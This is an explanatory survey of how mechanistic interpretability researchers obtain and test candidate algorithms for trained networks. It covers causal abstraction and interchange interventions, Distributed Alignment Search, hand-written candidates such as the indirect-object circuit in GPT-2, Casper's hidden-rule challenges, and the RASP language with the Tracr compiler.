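# Where candidate algorithms come from when interpreting a trained network

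## What a candidate algorithm is and how it is tested against a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then adjusts the network's weights, often billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Anyone with access to the weights can read them, but they come with no description of the procedure they carry out. To describe that procedure, a researcher needs a candidate algorithm, which is a step-by-step procedure that might account for how the network computes its outputs and that the researcher can check against what happens inside. Researchers write candidates by hand, borrow them from linguistics or statistics, read them off the weights, extract them with an automatic procedure or ask a language model to guess.

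Inputs and outputs alone do not reveal which algorithm a network runs. One program might sort a list by swapping neighbours until nothing is out of order, and another by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results. Both return the same output for every list, so testing more lists cannot show which program is running. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) note in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, since one can always add useless steps. The choice between them matters in practice. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes the hope behind much of this work, that once researchers know the high-level computation, they can translate a change in one of its variables into a change to particular neurons, and so steer the network.

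The usual vocabulary comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels for describing a system (recounted in Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers which representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical medium carries out those steps. Candidate algorithms belong to the algorithmic level. For a network that sorts, the computational level is sorting, the algorithmic level might be splitting and merging, and the implementation level is matrix multiplication on chips.

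Researchers know the implementation level of a trained network almost completely, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without interpretation, the only algorithm anyone can name is the forward pass, the whole sequence of multiplications from input to output. That answer is correct but explains nothing. A useful candidate has to be much simpler than the network and still match its intermediate steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this match explanatory faithfulness, as opposed to behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, so an explanation of a network may have parts that cross it.

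### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of numbers. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. They vary with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training.

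Each token has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from this stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers wrote. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers pass each token's vector separately through a bank of neurons with a non-linear function.

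If one rotated the residual stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it to match, the network would behave exactly the same. The individual coordinates of the stream therefore have no special status, and a quantity that the network uses may lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of them. Several such directions span a subspace, and layers can keep different pieces of information in different subspaces.

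A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is enough to produce a given behaviour, for instance a dozen attention heads and the paths between them.

### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains its method of testing candidates through the example of a network that takes three numbers a, b and c and outputs their sum. Two programs for this task give the same output for every input. "AB-first" computes a+b, stores the result and then adds c. "BC-first" computes b+c, stores the result and then adds a.

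To test the candidate algorithms, a researcher writes each as a causal model, a graph in which each variable is computed from its parents. The researcher can then overwrite a variable and follow the effect. For example, the base input might be (1,2,3) and the source input (4,5,7). AB-first stores 4+5 = 9 on the source and 1+2 = 3 on the base. If the researcher runs it on the base but replaces the stored 3 with 9, it adds the base's c and returns 9+3 = 12. BC-first stores 5+7 = 12 on the source, so the same replacement makes it add the base's a and return 1+12 = 13.

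| Run on base (1,2,3) | AB-first | BC-first |
|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Stored value from (4,5,6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| Stored value from (4,5,7) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

The same operation on the network is called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on the source input and records the activations at some location, then runs it on the base input with the recorded activations substituted at that location. An output of 12 agrees with AB-first, an output of 13 agrees with BC-first, and any other number counts against both, at least for that location. Choosing the location requires an alignment map, a function that specifies which part of the activations stands for which variable of the candidate.

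The source input (4,5,6), which Geiger and colleagues used to illustrate the procedure, would not distinguish the two programs when the base input is (1,2,3). For a base (a,b,c) and a source (a′,b′,c′), AB-first predicts a′+b′+c and BC-first predicts a+b′+c′. These predictions differ exactly when a′−a differs from c′−c, and here both differences are 3.

Interchange accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the candidate predicts. If a network runs AB-first and stores a+b in one place, swapping the value there gives AB-first an accuracy of 100 percent. BC-first, tested at the same place, predicts the output correctly only when a′−a = c′−c, which happens in 6.7 percent of pairs if each number takes ten values with equal probability. Both programs would score 100 percent on a badly chosen set of pairs in which the first and third numbers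 always change by the same amount. The score therefore depends on the candidate, the alignment map and the set of input pairs.

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. It tests what the activations contain more directly than replacing them does, but it can succeed on information that the network never uses. Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network to show this. One unit holds a+b, another holds a+b+c and a third holds c, and the output copies only the unit that holds a+b+c. A probe reads a+b perfectly from the first unit, but replacing that unit's value with the one from (4,5,7) leaves the output for (1,2,3) at 6. The same thing happened in BERT, a language model that they had trained to judge how one sentence bears on the truth of another. Probes found the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested,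 while interchange interventions identified only a few.

Real networks are also messier than either addition program. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, until it added three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. They could locate the three numbers separately through layer 4, but only the complete sum by layer 11. In between, AB-first fitted only partially, but better than the other two orders. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second. One candidate, which stores a+b+c in a single variable and outputs that variable, scored 100 percent at every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it doesn't specify the order of addition.

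A partial score is hard to interpret. If 70 percent of interventions succeed, the candidate might be mostly right, or it might be misleading because the network does something else. Pîslar and colleagues propose assigning different inputs to different candidates and leaving the rest to the trivial model. On a Boolean logic task, single candidates covered at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75 percent. Combining candidates makes the claim about the network more accurate but also more complicated.

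### Learning where a variable sits

Early tests of this kind tried alignment maps one at a time, matching each variable to a group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail, using a network with two hidden units that computes "p and q". The network's weights rotate the input by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of p and q. When the base input is (false, true) and the source input is (true, true), replacing p with the source's value makes the candidate return true. Replacing the first hidden unit's activation with its value from the source gives the network an output score of about −0.26, which counts as false, so the candidate seems to fail. But if the pair of activations is rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap, one coordinate is exactly p and the other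 exactly q, and every intervention succeeds.

Distributed Alignment Search, or DAS, finds such a rotation by training. The researcher picks a layer, a candidate variable and a number of dimensions k. Let R be a matrix whose k rows are perpendicular directions of length one in activation space. The intervention replaces the base activations with

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base),

which swaps in the source's values along those k directions and leaves everything else as it was. The network finishes its computation from h_new. The method then compares the network's output with the output of the candidate after the matching replacement, and gradient descent adjusts R to shrink the difference. The network and the candidate both stay frozen, so only the alignment map changes. With k = 1 the result is a single direction, and with larger k it is a subspace. Choosing k took a manual search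 until *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version, Boundless DAS, that learns the size as well.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. DAS reached an interchange accuracy of 100 percent for a candidate that first computes the two equalities and then compares them, while brute-force search neuron by neuron reached 60 percent at best. A rival candidate that stores the identity of the first object scored near 50 percent, which is chance level.

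Two other results in the same work call for caution. In a fine-tuned BERT, DAS found a subspace that behaved perfectly as a variable for "this word entails that word". A second rotation then split the subspace almost perfectly into the identity of one word and the identity of the other, so the network had apparently stored the two words' identities rather than the relation between them. On untrained networks with random weights, DAS failed when the networks were small, but its score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A flexible enough search can find some of what it looks for in random structure, so a high score is stronger evidence when the same search fails on a random network of the same size.

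DAS has nonetheless held up well against other methods. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared several in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, and found DAS the best at locating variables. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of features without being told what to look for, did no better than raw neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported substantial further improvements from methods with non-linear components. DAS does better because it is supervised, and the supervision comes from the candidate's predictions, so somebody has to write the candidate before the search can start.

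### Which comes first, the algorithm or the circuit

Researchers work in one of two orders, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) calls "what-then-where" and "where-then-what". In what-then-where, a researcher proposes an algorithm and then searches the activations for its variables, as in the addition example.

Working where-then-what, a researcher looks for a circuit and interprets it afterwards. Typically this means scoring each component by how much the output changes when its activations are replaced, and keeping the components that matter most. Mueller and colleagues measure the result as

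faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty)),

where m is the network's preference for the correct answer over the answer that fits a contrasting input, and "empty" is the network with all components knocked out. A value of 1 means that the circuit shows the same preference as the whole network. It can reach 1 while nobody has any idea what the components do. Interpretation is a further step, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe as formulating hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact. So the need for a candidate comes later in this order of work, but it does come.

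Neither order provides much guidance on how to find a candidate algorithm. Méloux and colleagues observe that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidates to test, and that earlier work proposed a few by hand out of a vast space. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this step "highly ad hoc", even though the alignment step can be automatic and statistically rigorous. They add that for complex tasks it is often unclear how to formulate a plausible candidate. Even an easy task can have several candidates. To decide whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They coded each as a transformer in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts.

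The problem is milder where theory already offers candidate algorithms. In *Position*, Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) complain that circuit research often proceeds without clear hypotheses, and they call for more hypothesis-driven work. They suggest tasks such as finding a route through a graph, for which textbooks supply breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. But a textbook list helps only if the network's algorithm is on it. The small transformer that Sharkey and colleagues cite did modular addition with a Fourier transform, where a person would expect simple carrying, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

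A poor supply of candidates matters more because the test cannot be trusted to reject every wrong one. Alignment is necessary, as Sun and Toneva stress, but it does not guarantee that the network runs the algorithm. In networks small enough to search exhaustively, Méloux and colleagues found many incompatible explanations with perfect scores.

Since then, researchers have taken some steps towards generating candidates more systematically. Puyin, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort inputs by whether a candidate's predictions hold, and use the difference between the two groups to find distinctions that the candidate lacks. Applied repeatedly to a toy logic task, the procedure recovered a working hypothesis from scratch. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* removes the need for an initial proposal. It proves that an existing causal discovery algorithm identifies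 a valid high-level model for systems whose causal graphs have a particular low-rank structure.

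## Candidates written by hand from an analysis of the task

The most direct source of candidates is the task itself. A researcher works out a way to solve the task without examining the network, then writes it as a causal model. The model's intermediate variables are the quantities computed on the way to the answer. For two-digit addition, most people would include a carry. Candidates for the same task differ only in which of these variables they include and the order in which they compute them.

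Pîslar and colleagues keep these choices manageable by giving each causal model a single intermediate variable, P. For adding x, y and z, P can be one of the numbers, the sum of two of them or the sum of all three, which makes seven models. Each model is a hypothesis about what one layer of the network stores, not a complete algorithm, so the order of the steps has to be inferred by comparing layers. If the network adds x and y first, the model with P = x should fit the early layers and the model with P = x+y should fit later ones.

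Rival candidates can also come from a law of logic. In a second task, GPT-2 small evaluates expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". One candidate works out the part in brackets, then applies the outer "not". Another uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside, which turns the expression into "X or not Y". Both give the same output on all 64 possible inputs, but the De Morgan version stores flipped values and a swapped operator. They predict different results for an interchange intervention only if at least one of the two expressions starts with "not", so the choice of input pairs matters here as well.

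### Four programs for checking a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu and colleagues applied this approach to a much larger network, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. They asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two given amounts, then gave it a price. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. Alpaca answered correctly 85 percent of the time when the two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart. The researchers excluded other brackets because Alpaca made too many errors on them.

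They wrote four candidates, each of which solves the task perfectly:

```
Left Boundary
    above_lower = (price >= lower)
    answer Yes if above_lower and price <= upper, otherwise No

Left and Right Boundary
    above_lower = (price >= lower)
    below_upper = (price <= upper)
    answer Yes if above_lower and below_upper, otherwise No

Mid-point Distance
    midpoint = (lower + upper) / 2
    answer Yes if |price - midpoint| <= (upper - lower) / 2, otherwise No

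Bracket Identity
    bracket = (lower, upper)
    answer Yes if price lies inside bracket, otherwise No
```

Interventions can distinguish these candidates. For example, suppose the base input has the bracket 3.00 to 8.00 and the price 2.00, so the correct answer is No, and the source input has the bracket 4.00 to 9.00 and the price 5.00. Under Left Boundary, the intervention copies the source's value for above_lower, which is true, and since 2.00 is also below 8.00, the answer becomes Yes. Under Bracket Identity, it copies the source's bracket, and 2.00 lies outside it, so the answer stays No. The table gives the predictions for this source and another one, followed by the best interchange accuracy that Wu and colleagues found for each candidate. The last column gives the approximate score when a random rotation replaces the learned alignment map.

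| Candidate (variable replaced) | Source 4.00–9.00, price 5.00 | Source 2.50–5.50, price 1.00 | Best interchange accuracy | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left Boundary (above_lower) | Yes | No | 90% | 50% |
| Left and Right Boundary (above_lower) | Yes | No | 86% | 50% |
| Mid-point Distance (midpoint) | No | Yes | 70% | 60% |
| Bracket Identity (bracket) | No | No | 72% | 60% |

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca checks the price against the bounds and doesn't use a midpoint or treat the bracket as a unit. The results appear about a third of the way through the network, at a position just after the price, and later layers copy them to the final token. A score can exceed Alpaca's own score of 85 percent because an intervention sometimes corrects a mistake.

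Transfer tests are the best evidence that the search had not simply fitted noise. An alignment map trained on the bracket 5.49 to 8.49 worked equally well on 2.51 to 5.51, with about 95 percent accuracy. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No", lowered accuracy by only a few points. When the researchers ran the search on a LLaMA with random weights, accuracy reached up to 69 percent, close to the 66 percent from always giving the most common answer, but it fell to zero in the transfer tests.

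Two of the four programs, Left Boundary and Left and Right Boundary, are compatible, since the first just leaves the upper check unspecified. The low scores for the other two apply only to the tokens from the price onwards, where the search was run. Alpaca may well represent the bracket at the earlier tokens that state it, and in some form it has to, since it can't check a bound without representing it.

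### When no single candidate fits every input

A hand-written candidate often fits a network on only some inputs, and a researcher can narrow the claim to those inputs. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2021 by building a graph in which each point is an input. They joined two inputs if swapping activations between them gave the predicted output in both directions, then looked for the largest set of inputs that were all joined to each other. The candidate correctly predicts every swap within that set, but an input is left out if it fails with even one member.

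The combined causal models of Pîslar and colleagues relax this requirement by dividing the inputs among several candidates. The researcher first sets a minimum interchange accuracy. For each candidate, a program ranks the inputs by how often interventions on them succeed, then adds them one by one as long as the average accuracy stays above the minimum. The candidate with the largest set gets those inputs, and the program repeats the process with what remains. Any leftover inputs go to the trivial model, which makes no claim about intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues define the combination's strength as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

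The best example of combining causal models comes from the logic task. One model stores whether X has a "not" directly in front of it. Another, taken from the De Morgan candidate, stores the value of X after both the inner and the outer operator are applied. Together they explain 88 percent of the inputs with perfect accuracy, far more than either alone. The advantage disappears once the required accuracy drops to 80 percent, because single candidates can then cover all the inputs too.

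The drawback is that the program sorts inputs by their scores rather than by a property a person could name. Pîslar and colleagues give the example of a network that adds in one order when x is at most 3 and in another when x is between 4 and 6. Such a rule would be a real discovery about the network, and researchers could test it on new inputs. But the procedure does not look for such rules, so a combination can fit well without explaining why the network would treat two inputs differently.

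### Naming the parts after looking at them

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked largely in the opposite direction, from the components of GPT-2 small to a description. They studied indirect object identification, in which the network should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They chose this task partly because an obvious program solves it by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. But the program doesn't show which components carry out which step, so they identified these by tracing the computation back from the output.

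"Interpretability in the Wild" uses path patching, a narrow kind of interchange intervention. It replaces only what one attention head sends to one chosen destination, using activations from a sentence with three unrelated names. If the head matters to that destination, the network's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrinks.

Three heads in the late layers stood out when the output was the destination. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens and reads more from those that get more of it. On average, these heads gave 59 percent of their attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whichever name they attend to, and called them name mover heads. To check this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95 percent of the time, compared with under 20 percent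 for an average head.

Next they asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". Four heads in earlier layers had a large effect, and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject. One step further back, they found two heads that attend from the second "John" to the first, and named them duplicate token heads. Two others attend to the token right after the first "John", which is the usual pattern of induction heads, a known type that helps a network continue a sequence it has seen before.

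Each name combines an observed attention pattern with a guess about the head's purpose, and the support for the guess varies. The copying test strongly supports the guess about name movers. Duplicate token heads attend to repeated tokens in random text, but Wang and colleagues ran out of time to confirm from the weights what these heads write. The induction heads here supply the position of the first "John", which their name doesn't suggest, and how they do so remained unclear.

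This position signal is also the best argument for looking at components. The S-inhibition heads pass on both the name to avoid and its position, and the position has the larger effect. A researcher who wrote "remove any name that occurs twice" from the task description would have had no reason to think of the position signal, and would not have expected the backup heads either. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5 percent because these backup heads took over their function.

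The finished circuit has 26 heads and retains 87 percent of the network's preference for the right name. It also led to a prediction that proved correct. If the network relies on duplication, it should do worse when both names occur twice. It preferred the wrong name in 23 percent of such passages, compared with 0.4 percent when the extra mention was of the subject instead. The account is still incomplete, because a targeted search found groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the whole network very differently.

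The role names have since become standard, and people sometimes use them more loosely than the experiments allow. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong answer, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they act on where the name movers attend. (GPT-5 makes the same slip when it recites the roles in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026).)

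### Setting the weights by hand

An older project on image recognition went further and turned its candidate into a working network. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. It contains a family of neurons that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Their inputs include cruder curve detectors from an earlier layer, and the positive weights on those inputs form a curve. In effect, each neuron is excited by short pieces of curve at each point along an arc and inhibited by pieces that bend the opposite way.

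If the neurons work this way, it should be possible to build them without copying the learned weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand. They showed drawn curves to the learned and hand-built neurons, and the responses were similar across a range of angles and radii. This is a demanding test of a candidate, because they could not have chosen weights for a step that was described vaguely.

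But the hand-set version shows only that the described mechanism is enough to detect curves. Olah and colleagues say they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the original, and the hand-set version could not handle colours and textures as the learned one does. The family of neurons was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find further curve detectors that are not visible in single neurons.

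### A challenge with hidden rules

In all of these studies the researchers chose the task, so they could choose one they expected to explain. Stephen Casper criticises the field for this habit in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. To avoid it, he trained two small networks on labels generated by secret rules and invited others to recover the rules from the networks. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges, though their solution to one came with a reservation.

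Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, studied a network that labels images of handwritten digits 0 or 1. They found that 48 of the 200 neurons in one layer respond to images that resemble a particular handwritten "1", which Casper had published as a hint. Another 31 respond to its negative, with black and white exchanged, and the other 121 do nothing. The network outputs 1 if either group responds strongly. They wrote a formula that subtracts one half from each pixel of the "1", multiplies the result by the matching pixel of the input image, and adds up the products. It assigns label 0 if the total falls in a middle range, and it agreed with the network on 96.2 percent of images.

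Casper's rule was different on paper. It added up the absolute differences between the image and the "1", and gave label 0 to images at a medium distance. The two rules are nearly the same, however. If a pixel of the "1" has the value c, either 0 or 1, and the image's pixel has a value x between 0 and 1, then

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½).

Summed over all pixels, Casper's distance equals a constant minus twice Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's total, so middle values of one correspond to middle values of the other. This relation is exact except at grey pixels in the "1". Casper accepted the solution, although neither formula includes the two groups of detectors that the network uses.

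The other challenge produced a much wider gap. A transformer with one layer receives two numbers x and y from 0 to 112 and outputs 0 or 1. Casper's hidden program keeps a running score:

1. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5 and add the result.
4. Add 5.5 if y < 133 − x and the score is below −3.
5. Output 1 if the score is at least 0, and otherwise 0.

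Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found nothing like this in the network. In the follow-up to *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, they describe a procedure that amounts to

output 1 if a[x] + b[y] > s and c[x] + d[y] > t,

where a, b, c and d are learned lists with one entry for each number, and s and t are thresholds. This simplified version matches 91.5 percent of the network's outputs. They argued that the network had mostly memorised its training examples and filled in the rest from nearby ones, so that nobody could recover the original program from it. Casper had asked for that program, but he found the argument convincing and declared the challenge solved with an asterisk. He also took it as a warning: if networks often interpolate between examples, researchers who search for a compact program may be looking for something that isn't there.

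*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* argues instead that the same network runs a coherent algorithm. For a fixed x, Casper's program only compares y with a few thresholds, so the output changes at most twice as y increases. A network could learn one pattern for each x, along with the points where the output changes. Four neurons, hand-picked from 1,024, reproduce 98.7 percent of the network's outputs and seem to produce parts of these patterns. The post offers no independent test of the mechanism, and its author is not certain of it. Both accounts rely on stored values for each x, so part of the disagreement is about how orderly a table must be to count as an algorithm.

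Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* continue the format in an easier form. These monthly challenges disclose the task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence, so solvers only have to find the network's algorithm.

### Where hand-written candidates run out

If Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had known Casper's program, they could have tested it as a candidate and would presumably have seen it fail, but that failure would not have led them to the four lists. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their own work has the same limit. They could test only the causal models they thought of, and finding none of them in the network does not prove that it lacks a simple structure. Such a structure may also use variables that people don't expect. For example, InceptionV1 has neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, probably to find the edges of objects against a blurred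 background. Olah and colleagues had not anticipated these neurons and were confused at first, though the neurons seemed simple in retrospect.

Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by studying tasks for which they can write a program. Even the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests methods for locating variables on tasks like arithmetic and identifying indirect objects. The intermediate variables are far harder to specify when a language model summarises a contract or decides whether a joke is funny. People can do both but can't write down the steps, so a researcher who starts from the task has little on which to base a candidate algorithm.

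## Candidates written in a programming language for transformers

Even when a researcher can write down the steps of a task, a transformer may be unable to carry them out. A program that sorts by swapping neighbours needs more passes for some lists than for others, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers and works on all positions at once. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which rules out such programs because it has no loops that depend on the input. Every RASP program is a candidate that at least an idealised transformer could run. Sun and Toneva used RASP for their six permutation detectors.

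### Reversing a word

Every value in a RASP program is either a sequence as long as the input or a square table with one row and one column per position. A program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their indices. For the input "hey" these are [h, e, y] and [0, 1, 2]. It builds everything else with a few operations:

- Elementwise operations compute a new value at each position from values already there. For example, indices + 1 gives [1, 2, 3]. They correspond to MLP layers.
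- The operation "select" compares a key at every position with a query at every position and marks the pairs that meet a condition. The resulting table, called a selector, corresponds to the attention pattern of a head.
- The operation "aggregate" takes a selector and a sequence and averages, for each row, the values at the marked positions. It corresponds to the information that the head then moves.

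Two lines are enough to reverse a word:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For "hey" the length is 3, so the queries are [2, 1, 0]. Position 0 attends to the token at index 2, position 1 to the one at index 1, and position 2 to the one at index 0.

| Position (query) | h (0) | e (1) | y (2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (looks for 2) | – | – | marked | y |
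| 1 (looks for 1) | – | marked | – | e |
| 2 (looks for 0) | marked | – | – | h |

The program computes the length separately by putting a 1 at the first position and a 0 everywhere else, averaging over all three positions to get 1/3, and dividing 1 by the result. Each use of "aggregate" requires an attention head, and that head must be in a later layer than anything it depends on. Reversal therefore needs two layers with one head each, one for the length and one for the flip. Two aggregations in the same layer can share a head if they use the same selector.

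Counting is less direct, because attention heads average values rather than add them. Suppose a selector marks, for each letter of "hello", all positions with the same letter. The counts should form the histogram [1, 1, 2, 2, 1]. To compute them, every position also attends to an extra token at the start of the input, which has the value 1 while all other tokens have the value 0. If the selector marks w letters for a position, the average there is 1/(1+w), which is 1/3 for each "l". An MLP layer then turns this number x into 1/x − 1, which is 2. Without the start token, the program needs two heads instead of one.

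### The same tasks in trained networks

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the sizes their programs called for on eight tasks, including reversal, histograms, sorting and checking brackets. The best of four networks got at least 99.5 percent right on seven tasks and 96 percent on the eighth, listing tokens by frequency. The predicted sizes were therefore sufficient, and smaller networks often did much worse. On reversal, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 23.1 percent with one layer instead of two, and doubling the number of heads in the one-layer network raised it only to 41.2 percent. On the histogram without a start token, average accuracy fell from 99.9 to 91.9 percent with one head instead of two.

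A program can predict the right size even if the network uses a different algorithm. The learned attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, the histogram with a start token. On reversal, the second-layer head matched the program's flip selector, but the first-layer head favoured the last position, whereas the program spreads attention evenly to compute the length. The patterns did not match on the other six tasks.

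The clearest case is sorting, where networks with one layer fewer than the RASP program needs still reached 99.0 percent accuracy, or 99.9 percent with twice as many heads. The program works for any alphabet, but the training inputs used a small one, and the networks apparently exploited this by counting how often each symbol occurs. These counts are enough to determine which symbol belongs at each position without attending to the other tokens again. The RASP program would therefore have been the wrong explanation of these networks, although it gives the same outputs.

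Ordinary training had led the networks to a different solution, but they were able to run the program. Weiss and colleagues trained new networks on sorting and two other tasks, adding a penalty for attention that departed from the program's selectors. All exceeded 99 percent accuracy and seemed to reproduce the intended attention patterns.

### From a program to weights

Weiss and colleagues stopped at the layout of heads and layers. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, went on to the weights themselves. Tracr is a compiler, which here means software that turns a RASP program into a working transformer without any training. Their main example computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

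```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr translates it in six steps:

1. It traces the program to build a graph. An arrow leads from the tokens to is_x, and arrows from is_x and the indices lead to frac_prevs.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The lists are finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed in advance.
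3. It translates each variable separately. An MLP layer that works as a lookup table computes is_x, and an attention head computes frac_prevs. Tracr multiplies the head's attention scores by 100, so that nearly all attention goes to the marked tokens in equal shares.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers so that each comes after its inputs. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, starting with attention, so the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing here.
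5. It gives every variable its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, which no other variable uses at any layer.
6. It merges the blocks into ordinary weight matrices.

The finished network has a residual stream with 14 coordinates. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. A researcher can read the computation directly from the activations. On the input "xacx", the first MLP layer writes 1, 0, 0, 1 into the is_x coordinate, and the second attention layer writes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 into the frac_prevs coordinate.

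Some RASP programs need rewriting before Tracr can compile them. A RASP selector can mark tokens that meet either of two conditions, and it treats a token that meets both the same as a token that meets one. In a transformer, however, attention scores add up, so a token that met both conditions would score higher and take nearly all the attention. Lindner and colleagues proved that no choice of attention weights avoids this in general.

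### What compiled transformers are good for

A compiled transformer proves that the architecture can run the algorithm, at least up to the chosen input length. The proof covers a transformer without layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most real transformers include. Researchers can also test an interpretability tool on a compiled transformer by comparing the tool's results with the program, which they cannot do with a trained network whose algorithm is unknown. But a compiled transformer is no evidence that training would produce the same algorithm.

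An experiment by Lindner and colleagues shows how easily training departs from a program. Trained networks often store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. Compiled networks have no superposition, so the researchers trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, while freezing all other weights and penalising any change in the layers' outputs. The "x" counter kept its performance with 6 dimensions instead of 14.

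A compressed sorting network also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 would mean the same direction. Although the training was meant to preserve the program, the compressed network seemed to store one of the program's variables, each token's target position, as a single number, while the compiled version had a separate coordinate for each possible position.

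Lindner and colleagues list further differences from real language models. RASP's attention is all or nothing, and its programs return definite outputs, whereas components of a language model often just make some words more likely. The researchers also don't expect anyone to compile a full language model. A tool might succeed only because compiled networks are so tidy, so the researchers regard these tests as a "minimum bar".

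### Realistic weights with a known program

Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *InterpBench* by training new networks to follow compiled programs. They built on an existing method, interchange intervention training, in which the researcher assigns each part of the program to a component of the network, such as an attention head. During training, the researcher runs the same interchange intervention on the program and the network, and gradient descent reduces the difference between their outputs.

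This method never intervenes on components that have no counterpart in the program, so those components can do part of the computation while the network still passes every test. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of these components and penalised any effect on the output. They trained until the network matched the program in every test intervention and these swaps did not change the output in any test. With the older method, such components had often affected the output.

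InterpBench contains 86 such networks. Of these, 85 take their structure from programs compiled with Tracr, and the last follows a simplified version of the circuit Wang and colleagues found for identifying indirect objects. Their weights are distributed much like those of normally trained networks. Replacing the activations of components outside the intended circuit with their averages has no effect, but replacing them with zeros sometimes does. Gupta and colleagues concede that the intended circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, though many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

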